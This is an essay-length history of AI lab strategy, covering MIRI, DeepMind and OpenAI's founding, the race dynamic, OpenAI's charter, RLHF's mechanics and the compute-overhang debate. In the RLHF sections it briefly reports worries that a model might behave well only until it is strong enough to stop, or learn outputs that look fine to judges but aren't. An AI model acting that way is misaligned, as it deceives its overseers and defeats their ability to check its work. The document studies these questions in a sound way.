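Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligent machine, that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that the institute then switched it on. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The formal definition of "safe" might not match what the programmers meant, or they might have meant the wrong thing, or the machine might have a flawed model of the world that only shows up after it has changed a great deal. The institute itself said that a small error in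 any of these would be fatal, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, which pointed out that cryptographers still find mistakes in published security proofs after decades of practice.

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI". An agent works out which action would best achieve an aim and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the answer. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows you the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick you into taking it. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way and that AGI could too. People could ask a tool AGI for help with the safety problem, which might make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

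Yudkowsky replied that the calculation itself is dangerous. A program that searches through millions of plans for the one that scores best may return a plan that no human can check, and a person who carries it out is doing what the program would have done itself. This argument works well for very powerful systems but poorly for a route planner, and in 2012 nobody knew how many useful systems could exist between those extremes.

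Karnofsky also considered that people might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That seems right, but it implies that people will turn tools into agents unless something prevents it. Mallaby told Mounk about a recent visit to China, where ordinary people queued outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent to have engineers install an agent that could read their email and do their shopping. They wanted the agent to do work for them, not to gain power, and the AI researchers Mallaby met there were advising people not to download it.

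The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the criticism and agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

Wei Dai's complaint goes further, because he thinks the institute itself was racing. In 2025 he argued that as late as about 2013 MIRI, as the institute was by then called, planned to build a world-altering Friendly AI, and that this was recognizably a bad plan at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. In his view, MIRI would have been relying on its own untested theory of what moral claims mean, and a small team working fast and in secret could never have been confident enough to switch the machine on, so the plan was either pointless or reckless. It would also have given a few people power over everyone else without their consent. He also argued that the plan encouraged others, including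 the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

Several readers disputed Wei Dai's history. One, who had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered the plan as making technical progress, building a research field and improving the judgement of whoever ended up in charge. Wei Dai afterwards changed his wording from an AI that would "take over the world" to one that would alter it. But his main claim has decent support from the period. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Wei Dai also has an unusually good record here, since he had urged the institute since 2004 to publicise the dangers and look into enhancing human intelligence instead.

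The link to DeepMind is the weakest part of his case. One reader doubted that MIRI's plan to build an AI had influenced anyone. The reader thought Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail and was hardly trying to beat it. This objection does not apply to MIRI's talks and introductions.

### One careful leader

Hassabis hoped to have no competitors. According to Mallaby, as quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis shared the Singularity crowd's assumption that the safest route was a "singleton", a single project with no serious rival, though he was never part of that crowd. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence, much as the Manhattan Project had gathered physicists in New Mexico.

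Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, believes Hassabis meant to reach AGI first with Google's resources and then use the lead to make it safe, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. Kokotajlo was not at DeepMind and was speaking years later, so this is an outsider's reconstruction. *Demis Hassabis*, a page in a wiki about Scott Alexander's blog, gives some separate support for the second step. It records a remark by Alexander that Hassabis sometimes says he might slow DeepMind down once it gets close to superintelligence.

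"Might" and "close" are vague, but the plan is coherent. It eases the pressure to cut safety, because a company two years ahead of its nearest rival can stop for almost two years and still finish first. The plan requires a long lead, a leader with the authority to use it up, and a way to tell when to stop.

DeepMind gave up much of its authority over its own work to get the lead in AI. By 2013 it was short of money, and Hassabis disliked how much time he spent raising it. Facebook offered more than Google, but after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also wanted to buy the company, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. In January 2014 Hassabis sold to Google, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

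DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control. Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board, and Google agreed to one. But a promise to slow down now depended on a parent company with shareholders. Google's founders understood Hassabis's aims but had stepped back from running the company, and by around 2017 Hassabis was in open tension with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who cared more about the near term. The reviewer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright, so perhaps DeepMind could have stayed independent too, though it would have been hard.

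Hassabis still wants a slowdown near the end, but he no longer expects one company to be far enough ahead to manage it alone. In July 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his proposal for an American body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

### "Someone other than Google"

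On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

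*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the exchange, along with other messages released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own posts. Each side had reasons to be selective about what it released, and parts are redacted. But the founders wrote these emails to each other at the time, so they are better evidence of motive than anything the founders have said since.

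In his message, Altman made the whole race argument in a few lines but gave no support for its first premise, which few people in these communities had tested. The researcher Brian Tomasik had written in 2013 about international cooperation as an alternative to an AI arms race, but even he suspected that MIRI's kind of technical research was worth more. Altman did want regulation and promised to support it aggressively. He and Musk were also preparing a public letter about it, but in June he suggested holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way.

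Altman and Musk's objection to DeepMind was mainly about concentrated power. Altman wanted AI for "individual empowerment", spread among many people, which he said seemed the safest version of the future. He suggested that five people should govern the technology and decide how to use it in hard cases: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funded Open Philanthropy. This plan would still have concentrated power in a few rich people, though in more than one person. Musk used stronger language, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that month, which OpenAI later published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was moving past 10%.

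Musk had other motives. He had tried and failed to buy DeepMind. Mallaby portrays him as still bitter a year later, calling Hassabis an evil genius partly because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Musk had also quarrelled at a party with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who accused him of being "speciesist" for worrying that AI might replace humanity. Google now owned DeepMind, and Page's remark would alarm many people who had no grudge.

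Hassabis had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, held at SpaceX, where they heard his plans. Both then backed a competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that, in Hassabis's view, they used what they had heard to double-cross him.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion because he thought the planned $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000, to $275,000. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined. Most of the researchers could still have earned more elsewhere, so money does not explain why they joined at the start. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, recorded that Facebook had verbally offered a colleague about $1.25 million a year.

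### Why a second careful laboratory spoils the first one's plan

Suppose DeepMind leads its careless rivals by 24 months. If it finishes without pausing, the risk of catastrophe is 40%, and each month it spends on safety at the end takes off one percentage point. It can use the full 24 months and bring the risk down to 16%. Now a second laboratory, every bit as careful, starts up and stays four months behind. If DeepMind pauses for longer than that, the newcomer overtakes it. If DeepMind doesn't trust the newcomer it will pause for four months at most, and the risk is 36%. (I have made up all of these numbers, and a real lead would be far harder to measure.)

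Nobody in this example is reckless. The second laboratory did damage because it was close behind and the first did not trust it. If the laboratories trusted each other, they could both stop and share the 24 months.

OpenAI's founders would have said that this leaves out the danger they cared about most, that whoever controls the first AGI would become a dictator. If the chance of that is t, and we assume for simplicity that a second laboratory removes it completely, the chance of a good outcome is 0.84 × (1 − t) with DeepMind alone and 0.64 with both laboratories. If t is 10%, DeepMind alone is better, at about 76%. If t is 30%, DeepMind alone gives only 59%, and the founders were right to start OpenAI. The two options are equal when t is about 24%. So a good part of the case for OpenAI rested on a judgement about the character of Demis Hassabis and the owners of Google, made by people who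 were competing with them.

Anyone who distrusts the second laboratory can reason the same way. Mallaby told Mounk that the early talks about OpenAI were about being safer than DeepMind, "a competitive safety thing", and that Anthropic's founders later repeated the pattern with OpenAI. He attributes this pattern to ordinary human willingness to accept technological risk, and in his book he leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The book's reviewer is not convinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than today's rivals cooperated on nuclear weapons.

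### Should AI be open?

OpenAI's first answer to concentrated power was to give its research away. Six days after OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog *Slate Star Codex*. He thought openness would be fine if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he argued that if AI jumped quickly from roughly human level to far beyond, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would let the least careful person with enough computers set the pace. While a careful group stopped to test its design, somebody else would download it and run it.

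On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted sent Alexander's essay to Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, had summarised the essay's argument accurately and largely accepted it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for now, and Musk replied "Yup".

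Critics go a bit too far when they use this email to argue that the openness was never sincere. The founders let the public believe in more openness than they planned, but they did not hide their reservations completely. In March 2016 Brockman prepared an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that giving research away might not be best in the longer term, and that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

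Sutskever's answer addresses Alexander's worry about the final stage, but not the years before it, when open research would help every other laboratory, including the one OpenAI was founded to beat. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

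### A board seat for $30 million

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had come to take the risks of AI much more seriously. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI did not especially need the money. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within twenty years, in which case a leading laboratory would matter a great deal. It also disclosed personal ties that could have biased its judgement. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and he shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

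Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had worked at GiveWell, attacked the decision in two posts in April 2017. "OpenAI makes humanity less safe" argued that if people could do anything useful to prepare for superintelligence, a second laboratory did harm by leaving less time to do it. His other post argued that the low price of the board seat was a problem. Some people considered the seat a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else. The obvious candidate was an endorsement, with the best-known funder of AI safety telling talented people worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work.

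I find the second argument stronger because it doesn't depend on how fast AI would have come otherwise. The grant could succeed only if a single director changed OpenAI's decisions, whereas OpenAI got the endorsement immediately.

An early test of the influence came in September 2017, when the founders were planning to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk's associate Shivon Zilis told him she had heard from Altman that Karnofsky was "irked" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million. So Karnofsky objected and was apparently prepared to back his objection with money, though this account is third-hand. OpenAI remained a non-profit that autumn, but Musk had broken off the talks for his own reasons two days before Zilis's message. By March 2018, Altman was working on a new structure in which large companies could invest for a return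 of up to fifty times their money.

The obvious alternative to Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant was to give more money to MIRI. A comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment research, points out that in 2016 this would have meant paying a small team to try to build a self-improving Friendly AI. Anyone who objects to the OpenAI grant because it funded an organization racing to build AI has to object to that as well.

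### The fight over control

The founders wanted a company because they had concluded that progress depended on computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a separate AI group at Google, had about 100,000 graphics chips, the processors that train AI models. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and wanted spending to rise exponentially every year after that. He thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. OpenAI had started as a counterweight to the leader, but it was now planning to take the lead itself, and Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

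Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him why they could not agree. OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him.

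They were equally critical of themselves. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had kept quiet about control because they thought their shares were good enough. Both had given up large salaries for the mission, and less than two years later they realized they were trading part of it for equity. Admitting this took courage, and it is probably the clearest evidence in the emails of how money affected the founders' judgement. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018.

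### The promise to stop competing

At the end of January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear it was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In April, OpenAI made this a public commitment in its charter.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

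This is a sensible answer to the problem OpenAI's founding had created. In the example with DeepMind four months ahead, DeepMind gets its 24 months back if its rival joins it instead of overtaking it. But a leader will dare to slow down only if it believes in advance that its rival will join it.

There were good reasons to doubt this commitment. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the condition had been met. It would have to estimate a competitor's chance of success from outside, and staff with shares, careers and years of work at stake would have strong reasons to put that chance just under 50%. If two laboratories were equally close to AGI, neither would clearly be first, so the condition might not be met when a race was most dangerous. The requirement that the other project be "value-aligned" was an even bigger obstacle. In 2018 the only project likely to reach AGI first was DeepMind,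 and OpenAI's founders had started it because they did not trust DeepMind with AGI. They never explained what Hassabis would have to do for DeepMind to qualify.

OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met. Eight months after the charter appeared, Musk, who by then had no say in what OpenAI did, wrote to its leaders that the probability of OpenAI being relevant was 0%. "Unfortunately," he added, in an email listed by The Tech Emails Files, "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." If he was right about the odds, OpenAI already had reason to consider the charter's question, but he did not suggest that it should help DeepMind.

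## 2017 to 2022: safety research that also made models more capable

OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before somebody worse did. Some of the safety researchers they hired wanted powerful models to study. Between 2017 and 2022, these researchers developed a training method that made language models much more obedient and therefore much easier to sell. Some of them also pushed OpenAI to build bigger models. People who worry about AI still argue over how much this work sped up the AI race.

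### "Prosaic" AI

Paul Christiano had co-written theoretical papers of the kind MIRI favoured, but he came to suspect that AGI might be "prosaic". He meant that people might build it by scaling up and refining existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, traces the influence of this idea in *What just happened*, his August 2026 history of the period. Christiano was arguing with two groups. One thought that nobody could do useful safety work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and the other that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. If both were wrong, researchers could start working on the neural networks they already had. Ngo thinks events have confirmed the forecast, since AGI is now much closer and nobody has needed a new theory of intelligence to get this far.

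In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) describes the method he had in mind, in which people would rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and developers would train the model to take the actions they rated highly. Nobody would have to write down human values as a formula. He expected the simple version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. He hoped to fix these problems by having AI help the judges. In "iterated amplification", people would use AI assistants to split a hard judgement into easier ones. In "debate", which his colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed, two AI systems would argue in front of a human judge.

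All these fixes required a model to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought this was impractical. He joined OpenAI that year and set out to show that it could work. He considered using an algorithm in place of human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling. The method worked with simple simulated robots and Atari games. He also tried it on a language model, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. He ended up running OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021) and left at the start of 2021.

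### The safety case for GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. According to *What just happened*, Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, in significant part by arguing that this would help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* Ngo quotes, that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback on, strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He also said that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI was trying to prepare by finding and handling things that weren't AGI but posed some of the same difficulties.

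The argument is sensible, within limits, because you can't test whether a model will follow a subtle instruction if it can't understand the instruction. Irving later told Sebastian Mallaby, the historian of DeepMind, that the team had struggled for a while to make language models obey, and then decided to make the models stronger. Christiano's experience also supports the argument. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he now thinks he was wrong by about a factor of a hundred.

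But this only shows that the research needed strong models. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build them, and Christiano seems to have preferred something like that. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI, while Irving supported it. Mallaby's book lists Christiano among the people who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

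Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Ngo's understanding is that he did so partly to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Around 2018, he had written a long unpublished document about the "big blob of compute", the hypothesis that computing power matters far more than clever ideas. Anyone who believes this should expect rivals to discover it before long, which is a reason to hurry but also to avoid showing them that scaling works, since they would then know to spend their money on it.

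Hao criticizes the safety case for assuming that AGI was coming whatever OpenAI did. In her view, only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Sam Altman's talent for fundraising, could have produced the race that followed. Ngo thinks this goes too far, because chips kept getting cheaper and somebody would eventually have trained large language models. But that could have happened several years later, and the safety case depended heavily on what people could have done with those years.

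### How RLHF works

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced several more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI corrected this with RLHF, using about 40 contractors. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and trained them in three steps:

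1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from about 33,000 prompts to predict the winners.
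3. The language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human had to rate anything at this stage.

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It learns scores such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

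P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time. In the third step the algorithm tries to maximise the average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π is the probability that the language model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that it would have done so before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages answers that the earlier model was very unlikely to give. Without it, the model can learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

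The method trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, which aren't always good answers. For example, InstructGPT often hedged when a simple question had a clear answer, and the researchers suspect this was because they had told the contractors to reward humility. Christiano's long-term worry was a much more serious version of this problem, in which a model learns to do things that look fine to the judges but aren't.

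### Beating a model a hundred times larger

The largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Raters preferred that InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

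InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the text it was given, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and when users asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues admit that in most cases their models follow instructions even if this could cause harm.

The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Alignment researchers worry about an "alignment tax", meaning any expense or loss of performance that would tempt developers to leave a model unaligned. Here the tax was that extra computation, the contractors' pay and a few lost points on some standard tests. The paper presents this as good news for safety, and it is, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety method with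 a low tax. The researchers also concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, which would have been equally good news for a company that cared only about profit.

How much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning matters for the later argument about blame. Ngo quotes the result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and wrongly states in a note that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The larger model was plain GPT-3, so the measured improvement combines the effect of RLHF with that of the first step, supervised fine-tuning on examples written by contractors. A fairer test is to compare the full method with supervised fine-tuning alone at the same model size. In that comparison, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This is a clear advantage, though raters can consistently prefer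 one answer to another without finding it much more useful.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

While Christiano's former team was working on InstructGPT, John Schulman's team at OpenAI was training GPT-3 to answer questions by looking things up. For *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), they built a text-based browser in which the model could search the web, follow links, scroll and save quotations before writing an answer with references. They collected about 6,000 examples of people doing this and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and picked the one its reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

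Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman giving a safety reason for the project, roughly that models would be more honest if they could look up information. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. But a reader of *What just happened* who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good reason to expect the project to help.

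OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ngo believes it inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A team member described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. A UBS study, quoted in a reader's comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. The UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet product that had grown faster.

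### Christiano, Habryka and the size of the effect

Christiano published his defence of RLHF on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers usually make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that few people would work on the ways RLHF might fail until somebody had built it and seen it fail. Methods such as debate also share many components with RLHF. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, argued in a 2026 reply to Ngo that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they could not have told whether the debating helped or whether all the improvement came from the human ratings.

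Christiano thought the downside was small. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people were increasingly certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not the top 10, and that he might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

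Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could think this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that RLHF would have been developed anyway, because ChatGPT appeared more than two years after GPT-3 and the only other capabilities lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

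DeepMind had also built an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, but it fits Habryka's argument. Irving led the project after moving from OpenAI, where he had worked on the same method. Demis Hassabis had expected it to fail because it seemed too easy, and he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

Christiano replied that ChatGPT impressed people because it was designed for conversation, anyone could easily try it, and most of them hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He expected that a version of ChatGPT trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

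No experiment settles this, but two comparisons come close. OpenAI had released one version of its model with supervised training and another with RLHF, and Christiano had seen tests in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. But the supervised version had learned from answers that people had rated highly, so it had also benefited from human feedback. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for its aggressive replies. People discussing it were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, but it had apparently not had RLHF. Habryka took it as a sign of what companies would have been stuck with if RLHF had not existed. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

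Their estimates were closer than they first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. He also worried that more companies would join the race and that regulation would become harder, effects that an estimate in weeks doesn't fully capture. These are guesses by two well-informed people, and the later boom in AI investment makes the low ones seem less likely to be right.

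If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano claimed, then his work did less good as well as less harm. If they would have done it two years later, he deserves blame for two years of more useful products and credit for two extra years of research on what comes after RLHF. He acknowledged this, writing that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters". But he also conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and only began working on later models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train the language models in the first place.

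### The overhang argument

Christiano also replied to people who wanted to avoid RLHF to slow AI down. He said that avoiding it would create an overhang, because people would underestimate what AI could do for longer and then catch up abruptly when they realised their mistake.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed overhangs in 2008, when the idea was mostly a background consideration. Later, people in the AI risk communities started using it as a reason to move quickly. They argued that if developers use up the easy improvements now, progress will be slower and safer when AI becomes dangerous.

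Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inputs to AI grow fourfold a year, with better chips and higher spending each contributing a factor of two. Developers then pause for two years, but chips keep improving.

| Time | Inputs without a pause | Inputs with a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 4 | 1 |
| After 2 years | 16 | 1, then 4 at once |
| After 3 years | 64 | 16 |

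When the two-year pause ends, chips are four times better, so developers can scale up fourfold at once. Without the pause, they would have scaled up fourfold after one year and sixteenfold after two. The pause therefore delays AI by only one year and replaces a year of gradual progress with a sudden jump.

The result depends on what continues during the pause. If inputs normally grow by a factor g each year, and the unused potential grows by a factor c each year of a pause lasting T years, the net delay is

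T × (1 − log c / log g).

With g = 4 and c = 2, a two-year pause produces a net delay of one year. But chipmakers improve their products partly because AI companies pay for them. If a pause cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 2 to about 1.4, the net delay would be a year and a half. If developers instead saved their money and could spend all of it on the day the pause ended, c would be 4 and the pause would cause no delay.

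In the table, growth is as fast after the pause as before it, so a jump long before AI is dangerous postpones the dangerous period without shortening it. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a pause that ends just as AI becomes dangerous than against going slowly early on. It supports hurrying in 2018 only if the slack would otherwise have lasted until the dangerous stage.

Christiano did try to show this in his version of the argument. He thought it would be significantly better if training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion. A company that has spent $1 billion can probably spend ten times as much on its next model, but a company that has spent $10 billion will find this harder. He also believed that most effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to posing a risk, so he valued extra time then much more than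 extra time earlier.

Sam Altman used the argument to defend OpenAI's whole strategy. In "Planning for AGI and Beyond", a February 2023 blog post, he argued that reaching AGI sooner would probably make takeoff slower, because the compute overhang would be smaller. Ngo remembers him arguing in person around that time that faster progress in algorithms would help for the same reason. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that relies on chips being scarce when AGI arrives.

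### Ngo's objection

In *What just happened*, Ngo complains that people chose whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would limit progress later. He calls this assumption a "bottleneck of the gaps". Some people wanted better algorithms, others wanted more investment or more public understanding of what AI can do, and others worked on getting American visas for AI researchers. If safety advocates find a reason to accelerate every input, no input is left to limit progress.

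Chips were the most plausible limit, because chip factories take a long time to build. But ChatGPT's success drew vast investment into chip supply. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. The products that were supposed to use up the overhang also brought in money for more chips, whereas the example in the table assumes that chips improve regardless of what AI developers do.

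Ngo's main objection is that many people who accepted the overhang argument, including Christiano, now take seriously a takeoff driven by software. In this scenario, AI systems do the work of AI researchers and improve algorithms so quickly that progress explodes without any new chips. If such a takeoff is coming, the wait for hardware was time before the explosion rather than wasted potential, and hurrying shortened it. Ngo does not expect such a takeoff himself, but he argues that people who fear one can't comfortably defend their past work by appealing to scarce hardware.

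One reader had a good reply, which was that everyone had always agreed that working faster would bring the takeoff forward, and the claim was only that the takeoff would then last longer. That claim still holds for a software-driven takeoff, because AI systems doing the research get less done on fewer chips. For example, hurrying might bring the takeoff forward by a year, to a time when the world has half as much computing power. If the takeoff's speed is proportional to computing power, a takeoff that would have lasted six months would then last twelve. The world would lose a year of preparation before the takeoff but gain six months during it, which is a good trade if a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

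It could be worth that much, if only because researchers would have the most dangerous systems available to study. But the benefit disappears if hurrying also attracts enough investment to double the supply of chips, because the takeoff then comes a year early and still lasts six months. The same reader accepted that this effect could undermine the argument. Another reader pointed out that the takeoff now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware investment, which would make past efforts to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. Marks, who defends much of the other work from this period, wrote that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

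Some people still think the argument may have been right. One reader suspects that if ChatGPT had not alerted everyone to AI, researchers might have remained unable to build AGI until much later, then built it much faster. There is no way to test this. But the argument depends on chips staying scarce, and there is much less reason to expect that now than in 2018.

### The record on motives

The documents show that safety was a real motive for much of this work. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, before OpenAI opened and long before anyone was selling chatbots. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues explain their alignment reasons at length and acknowledge that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues discuss what their findings imply for training models to answer questions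 truthfully, which fits the reason Ngo remembers Schulman giving.

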